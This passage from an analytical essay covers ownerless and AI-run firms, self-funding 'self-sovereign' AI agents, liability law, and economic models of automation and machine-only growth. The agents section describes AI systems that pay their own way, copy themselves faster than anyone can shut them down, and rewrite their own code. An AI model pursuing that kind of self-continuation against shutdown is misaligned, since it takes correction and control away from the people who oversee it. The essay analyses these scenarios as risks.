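LoPucki's argument is about control, so a company that an algorithm runs for a human shareholder would worry him even though a person could still claim its profits. One reply is that human criminals already hide behind shell companies and can use software to run them, so removing the last person may not help them much. Someone also has to open a bank account, and banks generally have to identify the people behind a business. But American governments still know little about who controls the companies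 they register. A 2021 law would have required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

### What legislatures have done

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI. These laws may not affect Bayern's method, because the legal person in his example is the LLC, and the program only makes its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 was more directly relevant, because it proposed to stop AI systems from owning property or holding management positions in companies.

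Wyoming was friendlier to organisations run by code. In 2021, it allowed a DAO, a group that makes decisions through rules written in software, to register as an LLC with the software as its manager. The software had to be open to changes, and the company would dissolve if it took no action for a year. In 2024, the state created a nonprofit form for such groups, which requires at least 100 members. Wyoming still expected an organisation managed by code to have members.

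Ordinary law already allows a firm whose profits no person can claim. As the legal scholar Henry Hansmann noted in 1980, a nonprofit may earn a profit but may not distribute it to the people who control it. A nonprofit hospital with a surplus is therefore an ownerless firm in the strict sense. But a firm escapes human direction only if it also has nobody in charge. Ownerless hospitals seldom alarm anyone, because trustees run them, patients choose whether to use them, and courts can remove trustees who abuse their position.

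### Agents that pay their own way

An AI system might reach that position without forming a company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as an AI system that can keep itself running without human help. Such a system must act without real-time supervision, earn and spend enough to sustain itself, move or copy itself so that no single company can easily shut it down, and adapt when circumstances change.

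They describe four levels on the way there. At Level 1, a sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can end its work by withdrawing them. An agent at Level 2 controls its own funds and expects to at least break even:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right cover running the AI model, using other tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed work. At Level 3, the agent can also start copies of itself faster than others shut them down. If others shut down two copies a day and it starts three, the group survives. A Level 4 agent can also change its own methods and code.

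Mona and Luna are at Level 1. Mona is far from breaking even, because on many days the cost of the AI model alone uses up the café's revenue, before rent, wages or coffee beans.

An agent that works only online has fewer bills. Qu and colleagues mention one that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, roughly ten cents a post. They also cite a system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a full week. An agent that matched both figures would have $32 left for all other expenses. But the figures come from different systems, and one good week doesn't show that an agent could keep covering its costs. In a 2025 test of freelance work that Qu and colleagues cite, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of projects to a professional standard, though agents have improved since.

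Breaking even does not make an agent ownerless, because that depends on who gets the $32. Qu and colleagues set out three possibilities for an agent and its copies:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. The developer gets nothing.
- All the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can take money out and so hinder their work.
- Each copy has a private wallet, and once the balance passes a set limit, it sends part of any further surplus to the developer. At a rate of one half, she would get $16 of the $32.

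Only the first arrangement produces something like an ownerless firm. Qu and colleagues expect the other two to appear earlier, because the developer earns money from them. Someone who has built a program that makes money will usually want to keep the money. Some people might still release an agent as an experiment or out of conviction, and a few of them could start many such firms if the agent can copy itself.

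An AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet would control its money without legally owning it. Anyone who has the wallet's key can spend the money, and software can have the key. But a program is not a legal person, so it cannot own property. If the developer is known, a court might decide that the coins are hers. If nobody can find her, the money may have no recognised owner, and courts may be unable to seize it.

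An agent with a human audience would still depend partly on human wants. If readers ignored its blog, its income would stop. But they couldn't control how it spent its savings, which could go toward more copies of itself. Qu and colleagues also note that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a platform called RentAHuman. A self-funding agent could therefore employ people to keep it running.

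### Someone to sue

If an agent like this caused harm, the victims would need someone to sue. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to provide that.

The law could require every AI agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that is liable for everything it does. But courts seldom hold people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a user who tells an agent to make a million dollars may have little idea how it will try. Under ordinary agency law, she is liable only for what it does within the authority she gave it, or appeared to give it, and such a vague instruction sets few limits on that authority.

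Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a person, as it does a corporation. The agent could then sue and be sued. A judgment against it would be worthless unless it owned assets that a court could seize.

A registered principal who has to pay for an agent's losses will want its profits too, so requiring one tends to ensure that the wealth has an owner. Legal personhood is meant to help victims, but it requires the agent to hold its own wealth. Unless the law also gives the agent shareholders, no person will have a claim on what remains after its debts, and the rule could unintentionally create firms without owners.

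Qu and colleagues suggest a limited form of personhood, under which an agent could be fined and would have to carry insurance. They warn that full personhood could protect people who use an agent for wrongdoing. They would prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, while the people who profit from the agent or enable it remain liable.

### A foundation for science

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives an example that combines most of these problems. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AIs in charge because he thinks people would be less faithful to the mission. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests all its income. If he later changes his mind, he has no say. No person receives the income or can influence how the foundation uses it, even though the AIs are doing exactly what he asked and so are not misaligned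 in the usual sense. The foundation could also grow faster than rivals that pay dividends.

People already run firms much like this. J. C. Jacobsen, the founder of the Carlsberg brewery, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and the foundation still controls the brewing company. But its board consists of scholars elected by the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters. They can reconsider what counts as good science, and the Academy can replace them.

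Whether Kulveit's foundation serves human wants depends partly on what it does with its discoveries. People benefit if it publishes a cure for malaria, but living people may never get anything they want from it if it uses each discovery only to make the next one. Ordinary charity law offers some protection, because an English judge held in 1981 that a research trust is charitable only if its findings are to reach the public. The philanthropist could avoid that rule by using a company, though he would give up the tax advantages of a charity.

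Even a foundation that published everything would fail the other half of the test, because people could not redirect its money when their wants changed. Courts would be less likely to help than in the case of the chapel candles, since there is always more science to do. If people came to care more about housing than about particle physics, the foundation could lawfully go on building particle accelerators as instructed.

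The philanthropist could fix this with a small change to the founding documents that lets a court or a board of people replace the AIs and revise the mission. But he chose AIs because he did not trust people to stick to his plan, and anyone who could correct the plan could also abandon it.

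## The argument that automation would run out of customers

Kulveit's foundation for science could ignore what people thought of its mission, but it would still need someone to buy its discoveries. A common argument holds that this need protects people, because firms that replace their workers with machines also get rid of their customers. It has four premises:

1. Automation reduces what firms pay in wages.
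2. People who live on wages do most of the buying.
3. Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.
4. Nothing else makes up for the lost spending.

If all four are true, sales fall and automation defeats itself. Firms would then stay bound to human buyers, whoever or whatever ran them.

The writer Martin Ford made this argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). It reached Wall Street in February 2026 through "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay by Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. The essay is financial fiction, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. It is set in June 2028, with US unemployment at 10.2% and share prices down 38%.

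### Malthus and Ricardo on gluts

During the slump that followed the Napoleonic Wars, economists were already arguing about whether producers could run out of customers. Thomas Malthus claimed in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820) that a country could suffer a general glut, in which firms make more of nearly everything than they can sell at a profit. If capitalists saved too much and used the savings to expand production, there would be more goods and too little desire to buy them. Malthus therefore saw a use for landlords and others who consumed without producing.

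His friend David Ricardo agreed that hatters could make too many hats but denied that everyone could make too much of everything. People sell in order to buy, he reasoned, and a capitalist who saves is spending the money on workers and materials. In an 1821 letter, he wrote that if machines did all the work, only capitalists could consume anything. That would be a disaster for workers, but capitalists would still buy what the machines made.

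Ricardo's reply works only if savers invest what they save. People can sell goods and keep the cash without buying anything, which is why John Maynard Keynes later sided with Malthus.

### When ten of wages becomes profit

A small invented economy shows how much depends on what happens to the extra profit. Its output is 100, prices are fixed, and there is no government or foreign trade. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners earn 40 and consume a quarter of it, or 10, and firms invest 30. Total spending is 60 + 10 + 30 = 100, so firms sell everything they make.

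Automation then shifts 10 from wages to profit, so workers and owners each get half of all income. The table shows where output settles under different assumptions about owners and firms.

| | Wages | Profits | Owners' consumption | Investment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Owners still consume a quarter, investment unchanged | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
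| Same, but firms invest 3.75 more | 45 | 45 | 11.25 | 33.75 | 90 |
| Same, but firms invest 7.5 more | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 100 |
| Owners consume all the extra profit | 50 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |

If investment stays at 30, spending at first drops by 7.5, because workers spend 10 less and owners only 2.5 more. Firms then produce less, which lowers wages and profits, so spending drops again. This repeats until output falls to 80. Owners then have a larger share of a smaller economy, and their profits are still 40.

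In the last two rows, firms sell as much as they ever did, but workers buy a sixth less.

### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain why owners might keep automating even if they gain nothing as a group.

In their model, *N* identical firms sell the same product. Each firm can have a task done by a worker at wage *w* or by AI at a lower cost *c*, which saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their wages through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending:

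ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the market equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/*N*. Its rivals lose the rest.

Suppose there are ten firms, a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $40. Workers spend 80% of their income on the product and recover nothing after a layoff. Automating a task saves $60 and removes $80 of spending, but the firm responsible bears only $8 of that. If every task is equally easy to automate, a firm's profit per task changes as follows:

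| | Nine rivals keep their workers | Nine rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | $0 | −$72 |
| Firm automates | +$52 | −$20 |

Each firm does better by automating, whatever its rivals do, yet when all ten automate, each is $20 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so firms would automate even if they foresaw the loss, and a voluntary agreement would not last because every member would gain by breaking it. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. A monopolist would keep its workers because it would bear the full $80.

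Firms end up worse off in this example because the lost spending exceeds the cost saving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also give a milder case, in which AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and they recover 30% of lost wages. Automating a $100 task then saves $70 and removes only $35 of spending, so all the firms gain from some automation. But they automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly if there are very many competitors and each further task is harder to automate than the last. The model's formulas imply that this excess cancels the whole gain in profits.

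Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn of firms automating their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand", but demand does not fall to zero in their basic model. Output is fixed, and the price falls until buyers take all of it, which reduces firms' profits.

The model also leaves out a lot of spending. In the basic version, owners buy nothing from the sector. In an extension, they spend some of their profit there, and the problem disappears if that fraction is at least ℓ/*s*. This threshold is half in the milder case and an impossible 133% in the ten-firm example. It exceeds 100% only because the model still omits any spending from the $40 that firms pay for each AI task. In a whole economy, that $40 is income for the AI company's staff, suppliers and shareholders. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the danger, since laid-off workers also buy less from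 other sectors. But owners and AI companies buy from other sectors too.

A single city may really lose spending to automation if its firms pay an AI supplier based elsewhere, though the world as a whole has no outside supplier. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region whose service firms can do this. Suppose a firm with a human team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales but has a fixed payroll of $40, while an automated firm keeps 60 cents and has no payroll. If every firm keeps its team, local wages raise each firm's sales to $140, and each earns $86, compared with $84 if it alone automated. If every firm automates, sales are only $110, and each earns $66, compared with $59 if it alone had a team. Both outcomes are stable, so the region can get stuck in the second even though firms earn more in the first. Local ownership of the firms does not prevent this, because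 the AI fees still leave the region.

### Which remedies work in the model

A tax on automation is the only remedy that fully works in the layoff trap. In the ten-firm example, the right tax is $72 per task, which is the loss a firm imposes on its rivals by automating that task. The tax turns the $52 gain from automating alone into a $20 loss, so the firm keeps its workers.

A tax on profits does nothing to slow automation, since a 30% tax still leaves the firm with $36.40 of its $52. A universal basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not it automates, so it doesn't change the decision to automate either. Retraining helps by raising the wages that displaced workers recover. Giving workers a share of profits also helps, but even if they received all the profits, they would spend only part of the money in the sector.

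Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask only whether each policy stops firms from automating too much. A basic income could fail that test and still give people money to buy things.

Banerjee and Wang reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, automated firms could pay firms that keep their teams, and the payments could end once all the teams were back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax would have to last as long as displaced workers earned less than before.

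### Fish and coconuts

Total output could shrink if the people with money no longer wanted much. The economist Alex Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing, the workers move to coconuts and benefit from cheaper fish. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers have no income. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners buy only 200.

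His basic model is short:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average fraction of income spent)

Baseline consumption is what people buy regardless of income, and it rises when prices fall. In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If labour gets 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar, and baseline consumption of 38 supports an output of 100. Then AI cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have nearly enough, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output drops to about 52.

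The size of the drop depends on how people respond to lower prices. After a 30% price cut, the same money buys 43% more. If baseline consumption rose by that much, to about 54, output would fall below 100 only if labour's share fell below about 37%. If baseline consumption doubled, labour's share would have to fall below 6% for output to drop below 100.

This version also assumes that savings never become investment. When Imas adds investment, which was 15% of output before AI, it has to rise above 50% to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to make that much investment worthwhile, output drops to about 37. The economy shrinks this badly only if labour's share collapses, owners have almost everything they want, investment fails to absorb their savings, and governments do not intervene. Imas answers the question in his title with "Probably not," and doubts that all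 four would happen together.

He also describes a danger almost opposite to the excess saving that worried Malthus, which is that people save too little. In a 2015 model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, young people save out of their wages, and those savings pay for the country's machines. As durable software pushes wages down, they save less and the stock of machines shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. With a higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off.

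### Testing the premises

Automation may lower wages less than in these examples. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's simulated share of income settles at about 40% if automation creates no new work for people and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. Both are far above Imas's 5%, though a more capable AI could take over the new tasks too.

Wage earners are the largest group of buyers but not the only one. Employees receive just under half of US income, while consumer spending is about 68% of GDP. Even if employees spent all of that income and paid no tax, more than a quarter of consumer spending would have to come from other sources, such as pensions, dividends, self-employment or borrowing.

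Owners do seem to spend less of each extra dollar. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, assume that rich households consume only one cent a year out of each extra dollar of wealth. But a small fraction of a very large gain can still be a lot of spending. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, Josh Bivens judged that gains in share prices had so far done more than AI investment to support spending, though he thought the gains were even more fragile than the investment. Owners may also keep finding things to want. Ikeuchi, in *Economics in the Age of AI*, notes that good locations would stay scarce even in a fully automated society. But buying land only passes money to its previous owner and doesn't require anyone to produce anything.

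The argument's weakest premise is that no other spending would fill the gap left by consumers. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis*, a trading firm's reply to the Citrini essay, points out that output cannot rise unless consumption, investment, government spending or net exports rises too. This rebuts the idea that GDP could grow while nobody buys anything, but it does not rule out a slump, because output and spending can fall together. Firms can even keep producing unsold goods for a while without breaking this accounting rule, because statisticians count additions to firms' stocks as investment.

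Falling prices are one way to replace the lost spending. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, observes that if AI put travel agents out of business, their customers would have more money for other things. This works best when competition forces firms to pass on their savings. Shearing sees more danger if a few technology firms collect the gains as profit and save them. A government could then tax the profits and spend the money, as it could have done for Malthus's glut. Governments spent heavily during the pandemic, so this is possible, though they might respond late.

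Central banks can also encourage spending by cutting interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf work through an example in which automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate constant, output falls to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7%. Firms don't invest more, because weak expected sales cancel out the attraction of the new technology. If the central bank instead does whatever is needed for full employment, output eventually rises by the full 10%. Workers then receive 57% of a larger economy, about 4.5% more than before, although their consumption falls at first.

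The same technology can therefore cause a slump or a boom. But the central bank may have to accept higher inflation early on. Later, full employment may require an interest rate below zero, which is hard to achieve when people can hold cash instead. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies could help with both problems, since they lower firms' costs and raise workers' incomes.

### Consumers and data centres in 2026

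So far, US firms have not run short of customers. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The first estimate was 3.4%. In that estimate, consumer spending grew 3.8% and business investment grew 12.7%, the fastest since 2020 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Investment in computers and related equipment grew 37.4%.

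Consumer spending still contributed more to growth than these percentages suggest. It made up 68% of GDP and added about 2.6 percentage points, roughly three quarters of the first estimate of growth. Some of the AI investment went to imported chips, which do not add to American output. Housing investment fell 3.3% and had declined in six of the last seven quarters, according to Wiseman (2026) in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*.

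There were some signs of weakness. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in September, according to *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reported that sales to American consumers and private investors grew 5.8% in the third quarter, and cited a forecast that this growth would slow to 2.9% in the next.

Labour's share of income was close to its lowest on record that quarter, yet consumers bought more. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to reduce sales straight away. But the decline has been gradual, and nobody knows how spending would hold up if wages collapsed within a few years.

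### A slump or a lasting limit

A slump is plausible if layoffs come faster than new spending. It could last for years, especially if governments were slow to respond and interest rates were already low. But a lack of customers would permanently limit automation only if owners kept piling up savings without ever consuming or investing them, and prices, governments and central banks all failed to make up for the lost spending.

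People could also lose out without any shortage of buyers. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) uses a model with flexible prices, in which all output is used. Some of it goes to households, and the rest replaces old equipment, pays for automation or goes to owners outside the country's households. Household consumption falls in a deliberately harsh scenario where automation makes equipment obsolete faster, workers lose skills and few households own the gains. It rises in a scenario with higher productivity and broader ownership. Bayraktar's rough indicators put the United States near the boundary between the two.

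Firms need customers, but those customers do not have to be their former workers. On Imas's island, the machines would keep feeding ten owners, much as Graeme expected in his comment on Scott Alexander's essay. An ownerless firm would not necessarily cause a glut either. If it reinvested all its profit, it would spend every dollar it earned, as Ricardo assumed savers do, and other firms could sell to it.

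## Whether firms can grow by selling only to one another

If every firm sold only to other firms and reinvested everything it produced, the firms would form a closed loop. A large loop would have plenty of buyers, but no human ones. Scott Alexander's steelmaker and robot builder, which paid each other in steel and robots, were a loop of two.

### Coal and iron

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from what is now Ukraine, began arguing in 1894 that capitalism did not need workers as customers. Many socialists of his time thought it did, and that it would keep having crises because workers were too poor to buy what they made.

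Tugan-Baranovsky relied on tables by Karl Marx, which divide industry into one department that makes means of production, such as coal and machines, and another that makes consumer goods. In these tables, all output is sold as long as the two departments grow in the right proportions. He concluded that only the proportions mattered. When a machine replaces a worker, demand for the worker's food falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises. In 1901 he claimed that total consumption could fall while total demand for goods rose. Rosa Luxemburg quoted this passage in *The Accumulation of Capital* in order to attack it.

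*Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (Bukharin, 1925) reprinted the most extreme version of the claim, which was Tugan-Baranovsky's. He imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who kept all the machines running. The capitalists could live off the output, or they could consume less and accumulate more. If they accumulated, industry would use coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, and each year's output would go into the next year's production until the minerals ran out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might seem "utter nonsense", but he believed it was true.

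### For whose sake?

Luxemburg, a Polish-born Marxist whose book came out in 1913, pointed out that his only proof was Marx's table with different numbers, which anyone could extend indefinitely on paper. She also asked who the capitalists would be expanding production for. It could not be for themselves, because they do not consume what they invest, or for the workers, because capitalists treat wages as a cost. Luxemburg called machines that exist to build more machines a "merry-go-round in thin air", and concluded that capitalism must find buyers outside itself. But this objection is about motives and does not refute the arithmetic.

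Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of evidence was that mining and machine-building were growing faster than the industries that made consumer goods. Karl Kautsky, another Marxist whom Luxemburg quotes, had a simpler explanation. A peasant family used to grow its own flax and make linen from it. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including cotton growers and the makers of rails and steam engines. More firms were selling to other firms, but the purpose was still to make a shirt. A growing share of sales between businesses is therefore poor evidence, then or now, that firms can grow by selling only to one another.

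Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet politician and economist, argued that people build machines to make particular things. More looms, for example, mean more cloth. If nobody bought the cloth, the weavers would stop ordering looms and the slump would spread back to iron and coal. But Bukharin conceded that this would not happen if coal and iron went only into producing more coal and iron. A general glut would then be impossible, because too much iron would just mean too little coal. He thought such a system had nothing to do with economic life, and that its last worker might as well sit idle all day.

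He also noticed that Tugan-Baranovsky's argument conflicted with the theory of value he accepted. Under that theory, which was like Menger's, coal that never contributes to anything a person uses should be worthless, so it is hard to see why anyone in the loop would pay for it.

### Robots and energy

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how goods could have prices in an economy like this. His model, published in German in 1937 and in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), can have any number of goods and processes that turn some goods into others. Firms make goods mainly out of other goods, and production can be circular, with two goods each used to make the other.

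The economy is closed, so nothing comes in from outside. Von Neumann looked for the fastest rate at which it could expand while keeping the same proportions. In the version that *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) presents, this means finding the largest number ρ for which every good satisfies:

amount produced ≥ ρ × amount used up in production

The economy can expand if the largest ρ is above one and must contract if that ρ is below one. Because the same ρ applies to every good, the good that is hardest to expand limits how fast the others can grow.

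Suppose there are only two goods, robots and energy. Making one robot uses up 0.4 robots, through wear, and 0.4 units of energy. Producing one unit of energy uses up 0.1 robots and 0.4 units of energy. The economy starts with 60 robots and 120 units of energy, and uses them like this:

| | Robots used up | Energy used up | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making robots | 40 | 40 | 100 robots |
| Producing energy | 20 | 80 | 200 units of energy |
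| Total | 60 | 120 | |

The economy now has 100 robots and 200 units of energy, so both have grown by two thirds. If firms use everything again, they will have about 167 robots and 333 units of energy at the end of the next period, and so on.

This is the fastest rate at which both goods can grow together, and it requires exactly two units of energy for each robot. An economy with 100 robots but only 100 units of energy would be short of energy. To restore that ratio in one period, firms could make only 83 robots and 167 units of energy, and half the original robots would stand idle.

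The prices follow from the same numbers. Suppose energy costs $1 a unit and a robot costs $2. The inputs for a robot then cost $1.20 and those for a unit of energy cost $0.60. Either way, a firm sells its product for two thirds more than it spent on inputs, so it has no reason to switch products. If a robot also cost $1, the margin would be 25% on robots and 100% on energy, and firms would move into energy until it became cheaper.

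Competition also determines the interest rate. A firm that borrows $1.20 to make a robot can sell it for $2. If lenders charged less than two thirds of the loan in interest, every firm could profit by borrowing more, and there would not be enough robots and energy for all of them to expand. If lenders charged more, no firm could repay. The interest rate therefore equals the growth rate, because at constant prices the ratio of output to input is the same in money as in goods.

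Von Neumann proved, under certain assumptions, that a growth rate and prices like these exist for any number of goods. This answers Bukharin's question about coal, because an ironmaker will pay for coal that helps make iron, even if no person ever uses the iron. But these prices measure only how useful a good is for making other goods, so they would be the same if there were no people.

Peskin (2019) observes in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that von Neumann's model does not distinguish between producers and consumers. Von Neumann was not trying to describe a world without people, and a worker's food can enter the model as an input in the same way as energy for a robot.

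### What happens when people take a share

In the example, the economy needs 60 of its 100 robots and 120 of its 200 units of energy to produce the same amount again. The remaining 40% is surplus. If people consume 10% of output, growth falls from 67% to 50%. If they consume 20%, it falls to 33%. At 40% growth stops, and above that the economy shrinks.

The interest rate can then be higher than the growth rate. In a version of the model with consumption, which HET Website's *Von Neumann System* sets out, the relationship is:

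interest rate = growth rate ÷ (1 − share of profits consumed)

When people consume 20% of output in the robot economy, they consume half the profits. Growth is one third, and dividing it by the share of profits reinvested, one half, gives an interest rate of two thirds, the same as before. Balanced growth is still possible if consumers buy different amounts as prices and wages change, as Morishima (1960) showed in *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models*.

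The robot economy can also test Tugan-Baranovsky's claim that consumption can fall while demand rises. Luxemburg reported that wages in his table fell by a quarter every year. Suppose people start by consuming 20% of the robots and energy, and then cut their consumption by a quarter each period:

| Period | Output | Consumed | Reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $80 | $320 |
| 2 | $533 | $60 | $473 |
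| 3 | $789 | $45 | $744 |
| 4 | $1,240 | $34 | $1,206 |

Consumption falls by more than half while output triples, yet firms still sell every robot and unit of energy. Tugan-Baranovsky was right that this is possible.

Von Neumann's model assumes, as Ricardo did, that firms always invest whatever people do not consume. It therefore cannot show that a real economy would shift to firms selling only to one another without a slump.

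### Why firms have not already done this

Firms have never grown for long by selling only to each other, which is a reason to doubt that they can. The essay *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025) argues that firms facing weak consumer demand don't keep investing more and selling to each other because investment stops when it is no longer profitable. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had periods of rapid growth led by investment and government spending, but those periods all ended.

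The essay argues that investment stopped paying because progress depended on people. Cars, for example, made other industries more productive mainly by helping people get around. If AI can make discoveries and spread them across fields, machines might sustain growth without human consumers.

A simpler explanation, which does not depend on AI making discoveries, is that firms could make more machines but not more workers. Suppose each new robot also took one hour of human work, and people could supply only 500 hours per period. The robot economy would grow from 100 robots to 167, 278 and 463, but the next step would need 772 hours. Once all 500 hours were in use, extra robots and energy would have no workers to go with them, and further investment would earn little.

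This suggests that the need for human workers limited the loop more than the need for human consumers did. If robots could do all the work, the loop could also produce its own labour.

### An estimate from 398 industries

In the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies von Neumann's method to the US economy. He combines the government's input-output tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

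Real machines last for years, so his calculation is a little different from the robot example. For an economy with one industry, it would be:

growth rate = (1 − materials used up − worn-out equipment) ÷ capital needed

Suppose materials take 50 cents of each dollar of yearly output and replacing worn-out equipment takes 5 cents, leaving 45 cents to invest. If producing a dollar's worth of goods a year requires 75 cents of capital, the economy can grow by 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 60% a year. Binder did an equivalent calculation for all 398 industries at once, adjusting their relative sizes to find the fastest rate at which they could all grow together.

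The table shows how his estimate changes as he adds more costs. Each row includes the ones above it.

| Assumption | Factories run day and night, with realistic downtime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 0.59 | 0.95 |
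| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The rates compound continuously, so at 0.59 output grows by about 80% in a year and doubles in 1.2 years. At 0.95, it doubles in nine months. With Binder's illustrative level of consumption, doubling takes between 1.2 and 2.2 years. Judging by how much growth slows, people at that level get somewhat less than half of what the economy could otherwise invest.

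Binder assumes that robots and AI can do every job, but that technology otherwise stays as it is. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost continuously. The result does not depend much on these prices. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls from 0.56 to 0.33 with factories running as they do today, before accounting for mining and delays.

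The economy that grows fastest would make no consumer goods. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. This is close to Tugan-Baranovsky's world of coal and iron.

Some of what firms buy from each other today is for people. If a mining company buys lunch for its miners, the statistics count the food as an input to ore, like diesel. Firms also need offices, payroll departments and truck cabs because they employ people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes these costs and makes several less certain changes, such as building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. His estimated growth rate then rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which would mean doubling every four to eight months.

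### How much weight the estimate can bear

Energy is a bigger problem than ore. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up nearly all of the world's oil reserves. An all-electric economy could grow at a rate of 0.45 a year with solar power and batteries or 0.50 with nuclear power, compared with 0.79 using fossil fuels at today's costs. All three rates leave out the time it takes to build things.

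Today's economy also has too few machine-builders and too many restaurants to grow this fast right away. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two more to double again. The tables may hide narrow bottlenecks, because an industry that looks easy to expand could depend on a few factories that make the equipment for advanced chips.

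Full automation is the most demanding assumption. Binder replies that a few jobs robots cannot do would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This reply is fair if people can retrain for the remaining task, but much weaker if the task requires a rare skill.

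A person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that its analysis shows that firms could grow by selling only to one another, but provides very little evidence about how likely this is. This reading is right because an input-output table shows how much steel goes into a crane, but not whether anyone would order one.

Rapid growth also doesn't require firms to sell only to one another. Binder notes that people consume about 80% of output today. He calculates that an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. If an economy with the right mix of industries cut consumption from 80% of output to 50%, people would have more than before after about 14 months. They could keep getting richer for as long as the growth lasted, provided the owners shared the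 output with them.

### Reasons to wait

Luxemburg's question still needs an answer, because even if a machine economy could grow quickly, perhaps no one would want to build it. Alexander had the same doubt about his steelmaker and robot builder.

One answer is that people often build machines for what they can do with them later. The owner of the robot economy can consume 40% of its output each period and use the rest to replace what production used up. If he instead reinvests all the output for ten periods, the economy will be about 165 times as large, and so will his 40%. According to a related result, the turnpike theorem, someone who wants many consumer goods in the distant future does best to expand production as fast as possible for most of the time and switch to consumer goods only near the end. The name comes from drivers who go out of their way to use a fast road.

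An economy that produces nothing but machines may therefore still be serving people, if its owners are alive and can change direction. But after each ten periods, the owner can again get 165 times as much by waiting ten more, and if he always waits, he gets nothing. This may be a more plausible way into a closed loop than the chain of small errors Alexander imagined, since nobody has to misjudge what customers want. Real owners would usually stop waiting because they grow old and want to spend their money, but an algorithm told to maximise a fund's long-run value might keep waiting indefinitely.

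*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) offers a way to prevent this. It argues that an AI-run economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy. Any algorithm that plans production should therefore try to increase consumption, with each good weighted by its price. Goods that firms sell only to each other would not count in themselves. An economy in which firms only sold robots to one another would score zero, however large it became, until people bought robots for their own use.

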